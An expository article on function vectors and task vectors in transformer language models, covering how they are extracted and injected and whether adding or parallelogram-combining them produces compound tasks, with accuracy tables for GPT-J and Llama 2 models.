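# Adding and composing function vectors to produce compound tasks

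## What a function vector is and how it is tested

A function vector is a direction in a language model's activations that makes the model perform a particular task, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word, when the prompt contains no instructions or examples. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently described the closely related task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

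Suppose one vector makes a model output the first letter of a word, and another makes it capitalize its input. Vectors are lists of numbers, so two of the same length can be added, and the sum might make the model output a capitalized first letter. That would be a compound task, meaning a task defined from two or more simpler ones, here done in sequence. If sums like this work in general, models plausibly represent tasks in reusable parts. If they mostly fail, either a compound task has its own representation or the parts interact in some way that addition misses. Judging the evidence requires knowing where the vectors come from and what a good score is for a single task.

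### In-context learning and the hidden state

The vectors come from in-context learning (ICL): the model infers a task from input-output examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Consider this prompt:

> hot → cold, tall → short, early →

A capable language model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The same model would continue a list of English and French words with a French word. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must be in the activations it computes while processing the prompt.

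Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a vector, and the value of that vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer adds to this vector and leaves the earlier contents in place. Todd and colleagues write the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

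$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small neural network that processes each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in layer $\ell$. Attention heads move information from one token to another. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads each (448 in all), and each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

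Unrolling the equation shows that the hidden state is a running sum of everything the earlier layers have added. Each head's contribution is a vector of 4,096 entries in the same space, so an experimenter can record it, average it over many prompts, and add the average to the hidden state while the model processes another prompt. Later layers then take the altered sum as input. Adding a vector this way is called injection. A zero-shot prompt contains only a query, with no examples of the task.

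### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with something crude. They averaged the entire hidden state of the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. GPT-J then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. So the hidden state does carry the task, presumably along with much else. The full procedure tries to isolate the part that matters:

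1. For each task $t$, collect 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, all of which the model answers correctly. For every attention head, average its output at the last token over these prompts. Call the average $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Build corrupted prompts by shuffling the labels (hot → short, tall → cold), so that inputs and outputs no longer stand in any systematic relation. The model now gives the right answer less often.
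3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, overwrite the output of one head with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Average each head's gain over 25 corrupted prompts per task and over all the tasks (18 of them for GPT-J). Rank the heads by this score and keep the top ones as a set $\mathcal{A}$.
5. Sum the averages of the heads in $\mathcal{A}$.

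The gain in step 3, for a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ with correct answer $y$, is

$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The function vector from step 5 is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For GPT-J the set $\mathcal{A}$ has ten heads, because accuracy on most tasks stopped improving much beyond that number. The larger models use more, with 50 heads for Llama 2 13B and 100 for Llama 2 70B. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average. The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so GPT-J's antonym and country-capital vectors are sums over the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs. This makes it at least reasonable to add them.

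The experimenter adds the function vector to the last token's hidden state at about a third of the model's depth (layer 9 in GPT-J) and runs the remaining layers as usual. The experimenter then checks whether the most probable next token is the first token of the right answer.

It is slightly odd to sum outputs from heads in different layers and inject the total at one layer, so Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was about the same for most tasks, though it was worse for English-French translation and better for the past tense. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes in-context learning as collapsing when researchers erase the function-vector heads' activations, so these heads seem necessary for ordinary in-context learning as well as sufficient to trigger some of it.

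The vector does not contain the answer, and it cannot work as a fixed offset between word meanings. Suppose that adding an antonym vector $v$ to the representation of "big" gave that of "small". Since "big" is also the antonym of "small", adding $v$ again would have to give "big", so $2v = 0$ and $v$ is zero. Consistent with this, injection works in the early and middle layers but has almost no effect in the late ones, which suggests that the layers after the injection point carry out the task once the vector has triggered it. The result also depends on the query. When GPT-J processes "South Africa" with the country-capital vector added, the log probability of "Pret" (the start of "Pretoria") rises by 4.7, and that of "London" by only 1.3.

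### Task vectors, and adding against replacing

Hendel and colleagues used the whole hidden state instead of searching for heads. Their prompts look like the one above, with an arrow between input and output. They gave the model a set of examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the hidden state of the final arrow after some layer $L$. The dummy query matters because the arrow token can attend to the query, so a vector taken with the real query might already contain the answer. They then ran the model on a new prompt containing only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with the recorded one. They chose $L$ by accuracy on a development set.

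Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, injecting the state kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, whereas the same models without it reached only 10–20%. Results varied considerably by task. In GPT-J, naming capital cities scored 72% with the task vector and 80% with examples, but converting to lowercase scored 46% with the vector and 100% with examples. Another test combined examples of one task in the prompt with the injected vector of a different task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

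The literature sometimes blurs the difference between replacing a hidden state and adding to it. Replacement discards everything computed at the last token up to layer $L$, so later heads can read the query only from its own tokens. Addition keeps the existing state, so the outcome also depends on how large the added vector is. A rough comparison suggests that the choice matters. Todd and colleagues got only 9.5% zero-shot accuracy over six tasks when they added average whole hidden states in GPT-J, far below what Hendel and colleagues got when they replaced the state in the same model. The two papers used different prompts, tasks and layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method of injection.

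This difference matters for composition. A function vector is added to a hidden state, so the sum of two function vectors can be added in the same way. A task vector is a complete hidden state that also encodes the prompt format, the arrow and the dummy query. Adding two task vectors counts all of that twice, and replacing a hidden state with the sum puts the model in a state it would probably never reach on its own.

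Function vectors have a milder form of this problem, since the averages in step 1 include whatever the heads output on any text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests an alternative that subtracts each head's expected output on ordinary text and sums the deviations. On a task labelled "language", the subtraction raised the score from 0.27 to 0.40 with the heads that the original procedure selects. With heads chosen by the size of their deviations, it lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.37. The two sets of ten heads shared only two, so the exact vector that the original procedure produces is probably not canonical.

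### How well single vectors work

A sum of function vectors is unlikely to be reliable if the individual vectors are not. Todd and colleagues report average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural.

| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector |
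|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. GPT-J's 57.5% is therefore not its accuracy on all queries, although its unfiltered results were close to the filtered ones. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. In a separate breakdown for GPT-J, the country-capital vector reached 83.2% and the past-tense vector only 19.7%. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

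All of these models are old, and their scores are best read as the standard at the time of the first composition results. The method is not uniformly reliable on newer models either. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested function vectors on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models. On converting text to uppercase, where ICL scored 100% on all four, the function vector scored between 94% and 98% on three of them and 51% on Llama 3.1 8B. On translation, it ranged from 0% (Qwen3 4B) to 64% (Llama 3.1 8B). On reversing a sequence, its best score was 21%, on Qwen3 8B, where ICL scored 67%. The paper uses function vectors as a baseline for its own method, so more tuning might improve their scores. But on Qwen3 4B, a task vector from the same eight examples scored 44% on the translation task where the function vector scored 0%, so a function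 vector's failure does not show that the model lacks a usable representation of the task.

Some tasks may not fit into one vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the task-vector effect on a factual-knowledge task, but the same intervention left the model near chance (50%) on a two-way categorization task.

### What a composition test has to compare

An extracted vector comes from prompts that demonstrate the compound task. A composed vector comes from arithmetic on the vectors of other tasks, with no examples of the compound task. The arithmetic can be a plain sum $v_1 + v_2$ or a more elaborate formula, such as the three-vector combination that Todd and colleagues used on list tasks.

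Suppose a composed vector for "take the first letter and capitalize it" scores 60% on zero-shot prompts, where the model without any vector scores close to zero. We can conclude very little from that 60% without three other scores.

One baseline for a composed vector is the accuracy of in-context learning (ICL) on the compound task. Suppose the task is to give the first letter of a word in capitals. If the model gets 62% when it sees ten examples, a composed vector that scores just below that has recovered nearly all of the model's ability. If ICL gets 99%, the same score means that a good part is missing. If ICL also fails, the failure of a summed vector is only weak evidence about whether addition works, because the model may be unable to do the task at all.

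The accuracy of the extracted vector helps show whether a composed vector fails because of addition or because a single vector can't capture the task well. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if its accuracy is close to that of ICL and above the zero-shot score. If a vector extracted from the compound task's own demonstrations doesn't meet this standard, a composed vector of the same kind is unlikely to meet it. If a composed vector beats the extracted one, this suggests that the extraction was poor, which would make matching the extracted vector too easy a target.

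The remaining comparison is the accuracy of each component vector alone on the compound task. It is arguably the most important comparison, and the one experimenters most often omit. Suppose the summed vectors score 60%, but the first-letter vector alone scores 55% because the model tends to write single letters as capitals anyway. The capitalization vector has then added only five percentage points. The 60% would be a far stronger result if each component alone scored near zero. In their list experiments, Todd and colleagues reported the ICL and extracted-vector scores alongside the composed ones, but no score for a component alone. They also did not restrict the test to queries that the model answers correctly when given examples, so the composition scores are not directly comparable with the single-task averages in the table above.

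## What adding two vectors can and cannot specify

Arithmetic determines part of what a sum of two vectors can do, but only experiments can show whether a particular sum works. Adding two vectors loses some information about their tasks, and some compound tasks depend on that information more than others. Most of the derivations below are elementary and do not come from a published paper. Those that do are labeled with the paper's name.

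### Five kinds of compound task

The literature uses "composition" for several quite different things:

| How the simple tasks combine | Simple tasks | Query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select an item and transform it | last item of a list; country to capital | Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France | Paris |
| Apply $g$ to the output of $f$ | antonym; English to Spanish | bogus | auténtico |
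| Satisfy two constraints jointly | answer in French; answer in one word | What do bees make? | miel |
| Give either of two answers | country to capital; country to currency | Japan | Tokyo or yen |
| Apply a different rule to each type of input | country to capital; present to past tense | Japan; walk | Tokyo; walked |

The list example comes from Todd and colleagues, and the "bogus" example from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), whose 18 compound tasks all have the form $g(f(x))$.

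The sum $v_1 + v_2$ doesn't specify how the two tasks should combine. Suppose an experimenter adds the antonym vector to the English-Spanish vector and gives the model the query "bogus". If the tasks apply in sequence, the correct answer is "auténtico", but if they are alternatives, the correct answers are "authentic" and "falso". The injected vector is the same in both cases. An experimenter who scores only "auténtico" as correct has assumed that the tasks apply in sequence, and whether the model's output fits that assumption depends on how the later layers respond to the vector.

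Some kinds of compound task need less from those layers than others. For alternatives, the sum only has to raise the scores of two answers that the component vectors already raise separately. A rule that depends on the type of input could work if each vector has almost no effect on the other's inputs, such as the country-capital vector on "walk" and the past-tense vector on "Japan". For joint constraints, it may be enough for each vector to raise the scores of all outputs that meet its own constraint, because only outputs that meet both are raised twice. Applying $g$ to the output of $f$ seems harder, since $g$ has to act on a word that isn't in the prompt. Selecting an item from a list and transforming it is easier in this respect because the item is in the prompt.

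### First letter plus capitalization

Let $v_1$ be a vector for "give the first letter" and $v_2$ a vector for "capitalize", and let the query be "hello". Injecting $v_1$ alone should make "h" the most probable output, and injecting $v_2$ alone should make it "Hello". The compound task requires a third output, "H".

Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns every token a score (a logit), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Write $\Delta_x(v)[y]$ for the change in the score of output $y$ when the experimenter injects $v$ while the model processes the query $x$. If the later layers responded linearly to the injected vector, the effects would add:

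$$\Delta_x(v_1 + v_2)[y] = \Delta_x(v_1)[y] + \Delta_x(v_2)[y]$$

Here are two sets of made-up numbers, on the assumption that the three candidates start with equal scores:

| | "h" | "Hello" | "H" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: first-letter vector | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| Case 1: capitalization vector | 0 | +6 | +1 |
| Case 1: sum, if effects add | +6 | +6 | +2 |
| Case 2: first-letter vector | +6 | 0 | +4 |
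| Case 2: capitalization vector | 0 | +6 | +4 |
| Case 2: sum, if effects add | +6 | +6 | +8 |

In case 1, a linear response leaves "h" and "Hello" tied, with "H" far behind. The model can get the right answer only if its later layers combine the two instructions, for example by first producing a representation of "h" and then capitalizing it. In case 2, "H" ranks first without this step because each vector alone already makes it a close second.

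The component baseline from the previous section would not distinguish the two cases. Neither vector alone makes "H" the top output, so each would have 0% accuracy on the compound task, and if the sum succeeded, it would look like composition in either case. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to record how much each vector raises the score of "H" on its own and check whether the sum raises it by more than those two increases combined. Todd and colleagues already measured such changes in log probability for single vectors (the "South Africa" example above), so the extra work is small. Comparing "H" with "h" and "Hello" is safer than looking at "H" alone, since a token's log probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

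Case 2 is plausible. Todd and colleagues passed their function vectors directly through GPT-J's output step, which converts a hidden state into token probabilities. For the capitalization vector, the top tokens were "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter", "Actor" and "Container". So the vector seems to promote capitalized tokens to some extent regardless of the query, and it might also promote "H".

If the model does work in two steps, it has a limited number of layers in which to complete them. In GPT-J, the effect of injection falls off sharply about two thirds of the way through the network, roughly ten layers after the usual injection point. Within those layers, the model would have to find the first letter and then capitalize it, and the capitalization part of the sum would have to stay intact until the model has found the letter. This is a rough inference, since the falloff shows when a vector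 is injected too late to start a task, not when the model finishes one.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes the examples in a prompt as making roughly additive contributions to the function vector, weighted by attention. This doesn't show that adding vectors for different tasks produces a compound task, because the examples all belong to one task and the paper leaves open whether the signals interact nonlinearly in the layers that turn the vector into an output.

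### The order of the two tasks

Addition is commutative, so $v_1 + v_2 = v_2 + v_1$, but function composition often isn't. Taking the first letter of "hello" and capitalizing it gives "H" in either order. The order does matter for two operations from Khandelwal and Pavlick, dropping a word's last letter and reversing the word. With "responsible", dropping first gives "lbisnopser", while reversing first gives "elbisnopse". Order can also matter in arithmetic. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1418, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1408. The vector sum is the same for both orders, so for any query where the orders give different results, it can produce at most one of the two right answers.

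*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) uses this kind of sum. It adds a trained vector for the antonym task to one for English-French translation at the same layer, and tests the result on producing the French antonym. The notation $\tau' \circ \tau$ gives the order of the two tasks, which the sum $\Delta_\tau + \Delta_{\tau'}$ cannot represent. The order doesn't matter here, because translating the antonym and taking the antonym of the translation should normally lead to the same French word.

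In nine of the 18 tasks that Khandelwal and Pavlick list, only one order makes sense. A model can go from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year, but it can't look up the birth year first, because a book doesn't have one. In these tasks, the types of the inputs and outputs could supply the order that the sum lacks. Both orders are possible and give different answers in only four tasks: two that add a number and double, one that takes a remainder and doubles, and the letter task. When a task includes picking an item from a list, the order doesn't change the answer, because the capital of the last country is the last of the capitals.

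The order problem strictly limits what a sum can specify, but it affects a minority of the tasks that researchers tend to choose. It is also awkward to test. Even with ten examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved both the separate steps and the compound letter task for fewer than ten of 2,946 words, so a summed vector's failure on that task would be very weak evidence about order. The addition tasks would be a better test, because the same model solved enough of them for Khandelwal and Pavlick to analyse.

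Adding word vectors also loses order. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) studies sums of word vectors as representations of two-word phrases, and notes that a plain sum conflates "s t" with "t s". It solves this by labeling the surrounding words as near or far, so that a word has one vector as the first member of a phrase and another as the second. The equivalent for tasks would be separate vectors for "reverse, as the first step" and "reverse, as the second step". The obvious way to get these is from demonstrations of compound tasks, but avoiding such demonstrations is much of the point of composing. An alternative that doesn't need them is to inject the two original vectors at different layers, with the first task's vector earlier. This breaks the symmetry but doesn't guarantee that the model would run the tasks in that order.

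### Swapping one component of a task

The three-vector combination that Todd and colleagues used on their list tasks is:

$$v^*_{BD} = v_{AD} + v_{BC} - v_{AC}$$

The first subscript gives the item to select ($A$ for first, $B$ for last), and the second gives what to do with it ($C$ for copy, $D$ for name the capital). The formula is then Last-Capital = First-Capital + Last-Copy − First-Copy. For the list in the table above, the three vectors on the right side of the formula should produce "Rome", "France" and "Italy", and the composed vector should produce "Paris". The formula is called the parallelogram sum because the four vectors would be the corners of a parallelogram if it held exactly.

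To see when it holds, write the function vector of each task as

$$v_{ij} = c + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $c$ is a part that all four tasks share, $a_i$ depends only on which item to select, $b_j$ depends only on the transformation, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The remainder $e_{ij}$ is the interaction term. This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about the model, because any four vectors fit the equation with suitable remainders. Substituting gives

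$$v_{AD} + v_{BC} - v_{AC} = c + a_B + b_D + e_{AD} + e_{BC} - e_{AC}$$

and, since $v_{BD} = c + a_B + b_D + e_{BD}$,

$$v^*_{BD} = v_{BD} - (e_{BD} - e_{AD} - e_{BC} + e_{AC})$$

The parts for "first" and "copy" cancel, and the shared part $c$ appears once. The composed vector differs from the extracted one only by the bracketed combination of interaction terms, so the two vectors are identical if that combination is zero.

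A plain sum of First-Capital and Last-Copy does much worse on paper:

$$v_{AD} + v_{BC} = 2c + a_A + a_B + b_C + b_D + e_{AD} + e_{BC}$$

It counts the shared part twice, and it contains "first" alongside "last" and "copy" alongside "capital".

This also applies to tasks that don't involve lists. First-letter and capitalize fit the same grid if one choice is between the whole word and its first letter, and the other is between keeping the case and capitalizing. The fourth corner is then copying the word, so the parallelogram sum is first-letter + capitalize − copy. The plain sum leaves in a whole copy vector, which could plausibly push the model towards repeating an input such as "hello". The plain sum of antonym and translation also fails to subtract the copy vector.

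The shared component $c$ is probably substantial. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) models each activation as the sum of a wanted behaviour, a bias vector common to all activations, and noise, and removes the bias by subtracting an average. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applies the same correction to vectors that it averages from in-context learning prompts. Subtracting an average over ordinary text would probably not remove all of $c$, because every function vector also comes from prompts with the same question-and-answer format and a run of examples, which ordinary text lacks. The parallelogram sum avoids this problem because $v_{AC}$ comes from the same kind of prompt as the other two vectors.

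Only experiments can show how much harm the second copy of $c$ does. Models like GPT-J and Llama rescale the hidden state before each layer processes it, so a larger injected vector shrinks the relative share of everything else, including what the model has computed about the query. But if $c$ amounts to something like "continue the pattern", doubling it might even help.

### How large an interaction is too large

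The decomposition above is a small instance of analysis of variance, a standard statistical method. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the general version to a calendar problem. A prompt gives a period between two months, such as January to March, and the start of a second period of equal length, such as May. The model has to supply the end, July. They varied the three months independently, recorded the hidden state of the last token, and split it exactly into a mean, a term for each month alone, a term for each pair of months, and a term for all three together.

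Terms for single months cannot represent the length of the period, because length depends on two months jointly. By the same logic, July can have its own representation only in the three-way term. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, removing the interaction between the first two months sharply lowered accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction did so from about layer 18. When Arora and colleagues kept only the mean and the three-way interaction after layer 17, the model did better than with its full hidden state. The variables here are words in a prompt, not tasks, so the result doesn't measure any $e_{ij}$ for function vectors. But it does show that interaction terms, which a purely additive account leaves out, can carry nearly everything the model uses.

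In the same experiment, removing the other two pairwise interactions barely changed the output, even though their structure was similarly regular. An interaction term can therefore be measurable but have little effect on behaviour, so a parallelogram sum may be some distance from the extracted vector and still work.

Researchers often summarize interactions by their share of variance. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does this for the effects of the task and the current token on a hidden state, and treats a small share as confirming that an additive model is accurate. A small share is weaker evidence that a parallelogram sum is accurate. If $c$ is the average of the four vectors, and the $a$ and $b$ terms are average deviations from it, the four interaction terms must be equal up to sign, with $e_{BD} = e_{AC} = e$ and $e_{AD} = e_{BC} =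 -e$. The bracket in the formula then equals $4e$. Each vector differs from the additive model by only $\pm e$, but when one vector is predicted from the other three, all four differences add up in the error.

If the interaction accounts for 1% of the variance among the four vectors, the length of $e$ is 10% of the vectors' typical (root-mean-square) distance from their average, and the composed vector misses its target by 40% of that distance. At 5%, the miss is about 89%. An additive model could therefore describe four task vectors very well even when the parallelogram sum built from three of them is badly off. Todd and colleagues compared the composed and extracted vectors by accuracy alone, which can't show whether this happens. Subtracting one vector from the other gives the error directly.

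Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on complementary mechanisms in the model, which is a reason to expect small interactions on list tasks. The accuracies they report vary a lot between tasks, so this explanation probably doesn't hold equally well for all of them.

### Why the comparison with word analogies is only partial

The parallelogram is familiar from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the texts it occurs in. The standard example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives the exact condition for a linear analogy, which is that the four word vectors form a parallelogram. In practice, they only come close to forming one. *Analogies Explained* (2019) splits the gap between the computed vector and the one for "queen" into three statistical error terms, which together play much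 the same role as the bracketed interaction terms above.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that in word analogies, the computed vector often lies closest to one of the input words, and the expected answer ranks first only because researchers exclude the inputs from the candidates. Composed function vectors can fail in a similar way. The composed Last-Capital vector differs from First-Capital only by the difference between Last-Copy and First-Copy. If that difference is small, the composed vector is nearly First-Capital again, and the model will answer "Rome". This failure would show up in the model's output, since no answers are excluded, but it is still worth counting how often a composed vector produces the answer that one of its components would produce.

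The larger difference is that the corners are words in the word version and tasks in the function-vector version. In the word version, the differences between corners stand for relations. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), for instance, tests whether Athens − Greece equals Beijing − China in a language model's hidden states. In the function-vector version, "Greece" and "Athens" are merely a query and its answer.

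A function vector does more than shift a word by a fixed offset, such as one that turns any country into its capital. The antonym argument from the previous section shows this, and it extends to any cycle. If adding $v$ turned each day of the week into the next, seven additions would lead back to the start, so $7v = 0$ and again $v = 0$, which means no fixed offset can step through the cycle. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from mixed sequences of days, months, letters and numbers, and injected them into GPT-J. With the "next item" vector, "Sunday" gave "Monday", "December" gave "January" and "z" gave "a", where GPT-J without the vector repeated the query. The "previous item" vector turned "Monday" into "Sunday" and "January" into "December".

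The argument rules out fixed offsets but not every linear operation. Flipping the sign of one coordinate could swap "big" and "small", and flipping it again would restore them. Rotating by a seventh of a circle could step through the days of the week. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a matrix plus a constant offset approximated how models get from a subject to a related word for many relations, while an offset alone did poorly. For some relations, neither worked. On company CEOs, no linear method matched the model's output more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Adding a constant vector to the hidden state cannot itself flip or rotate anything, so the later layers must perform the operation, whether or not it is linear.

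Another possibility is that the vector only promotes the right sort of output word. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing new vectors that give almost the same token probabilities as the function vector when decoded directly. For country to capital, the vector reconstructed from the full vocabulary scored 29.0%, against 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, the gap was much smaller, at 48.2% against 39.6%. Promoting output words may therefore explain some of the effect, and that part would add easily in a sum, but it doesn't explain all of it.

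All of this concerns how one vector's effect changes with the query, but leaves open how two vectors combine on the same query. A model could turn "Sunday" into "Monday" by a highly nonlinear computation and still respond to $v_1 + v_2$ by adding the two vectors' effects on its output scores. It would then turn "hello" into "h" or "Hello" unless each vector alone had already raised the score of "H" nearly as much.

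## Picking an item from a list and transforming it

The parallelogram sum comes from the first composition experiment on function vectors, in Todd and colleagues' original paper. In all of their compound tasks, the query is a list, and the model has to pick the last item and transform it.

### The experiment

The worked example is Last-Capital, which should turn "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" into "Paris". Adding brackets to the formula makes the idea easier to see:

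$$\text{Last-Capital}^* = \text{First-Capital} + (\text{Last-Copy} - \text{First-Copy})$$

Last-Copy and First-Copy differ only in which item the model should pick, so subtracting the First-Copy vector from the Last-Copy vector should give a shift from "first" to "last". Adding this shift to the First-Capital vector should make the model name the capital of France instead of the capital of Italy. None of the three vectors comes from prompts that ask for the capital of the last country.

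Todd and colleagues did the same with seven other transformations. In each case, they compared the composed vector with a vector extracted from demonstrations of the compound task, and with ordinary ICL on ten examples. They injected both kinds of vector into zero-shot prompts, which contained a list but no indication of the task.

The table gives the accuracies for all three models tested. The pairs in brackets show how the last item should change. Most of these pairs come from *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, which lists Todd and colleagues' released data.

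| Task on the last item | GPT-J: ICL | extracted | composed | Llama 2 13B: ICL | extracted | composed | Llama 2 70B: ICL | extracted | composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym (wish → regret) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalize (peach → Peach) | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Country-capital (France → Paris) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
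| English-French (discussed → discuté) | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present-past (separate → separated) | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular-plural (spoon → spoons) | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalize-first-letter (remember → R) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
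| Product-company (iPhone 5 → Apple) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Unweighted average | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The averages are calculated from the other rows. The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.04 or less for each individual score, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little.

These scores cover all queries, unlike the main single-task scores, so a capital the model doesn't know counts as an error for ICL and for both vectors.

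### Three models, three patterns

In GPT-J, the composed vector beats the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, although the difference on plurals is only 0.01. It also beats ICL on three: country-capital (0.60 against 0.32), capitalize-first-letter (0.95 against 0.75) and product-company (0.41 against 0.35). The country-capital result is probably the most surprising in the table, because the composed vector was built without any examples of the task. It still scores nearly twice as high as ICL with ten examples, and four times as high as the vector extracted from such examples.

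Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the low ICL score, since GPT-J named 80% of capitals when Hendel and colleagues gave it one country at a time. More likely, GPT-J often fails to infer the task. Each example shows several countries and one city, and the model has to work out which country the city belongs to. First-Capital and Last-Copy may be easier to infer, but the composition results include no scores for either.

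Extracted vectors sometimes beat ICL too. On country-capital in Llama 2 70B, the extracted vector scores 0.91 and ICL 0.81, so ICL is a useful reference point here but not an upper bound. ICL depends on the ten examples in a single prompt, whereas a function vector averages over 100 prompts that all led to the right answer, so it may represent the task more cleanly than a typical prompt does.

In Llama 2 13B, the country-capital result reverses. ICL rises to 0.86 and the extracted vector to 0.73, but the composed vector falls to 0.37. The composed vector performs poorly even though the model handles the compound task well and has a good single vector for it. It also does worse than the extracted vector on antonyms and French, but clearly better on plurals and companies.

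In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector scores at least as high as the extracted one on all eight tasks. The largest difference is 0.08, and most are small enough to be noise, so the two perform about equally. The composed and extracted vectors score 0.94 and 0.93 on the past tense, 0.17 and 0.13 on French, and 0.34 each on companies. The match is fairly convincing because it holds even where both vectors do badly. If the sum were a crude imitation that happened to work on easy tasks, it probably wouldn't fail on the same tasks to the same degree.

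Three models are weak evidence that composition gets more reliable with size, and the country-capital scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.94. GPT-J also differs from the Llama models in more than size. It was trained on 402 billion tokens, against two trillion for Llama 2, and its function vectors sum the outputs of ten attention heads instead of 50 or 100. Todd and colleagues also extracted single-task vectors from GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 7B, but their composition tables cover neither, so it is unclear whether the 13B result or the 70B result is the exception.

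According to the paper's abstract, function vectors can be summed "to some extent". The project page describes this vector algebra as working well on many tasks, but the abstract's wording fits the tables better.

### Failures of addition and failures of the vector

The extracted vectors' scores separate two kinds of failure in these tables, one in the addition and one in the vectors themselves.

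The addition itself fails for country-capital in the 13B model. A single vector can trigger the task, since the extracted one does so 73% of the time, but the formula produces a different, worse vector. The interaction terms in the earlier decomposition don't cancel, and here that affects behaviour. The composed vector scores clearly below the extracted one in only three other cases: French in GPT-J (0.06 against 0.16), and antonyms and French in the 13B model. The extracted vectors are poor in all three. Todd and colleagues remark that some tasks resist composition even though ICL and extracted vectors perform well on them. Country-capital in the 13B model fits that remark far better than any other result in the tables.

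The vector method itself fails on French in the 70B model. ICL scores 0.84, so the model can do the task, but the extracted vector scores 0.13 and the composed one 0.17. The same happens with the past tense in the 13B model (ICL 0.96, extracted 0.22, composed 0.24) and plurals in GPT-J (0.90, 0.28 and 0.29). These results aren't evidence against adding vectors, because the composed vector does no worse than the extracted one in any of the three cases.

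Some of these failures have nothing to do with lists. Todd and colleagues mention that the 70B model's English-French vector performs poorly on single words too. For GPT-J, their paper has single-word scores for six of the eight transformations, which can stand beside the list scores:

| Transformation in GPT-J | Extracted vector, single word | Composed vector, last item of a list |
|---|---|---|
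| Capitalize | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Present-past | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Country-capital | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Singular-plural | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.48 | 0.07 |
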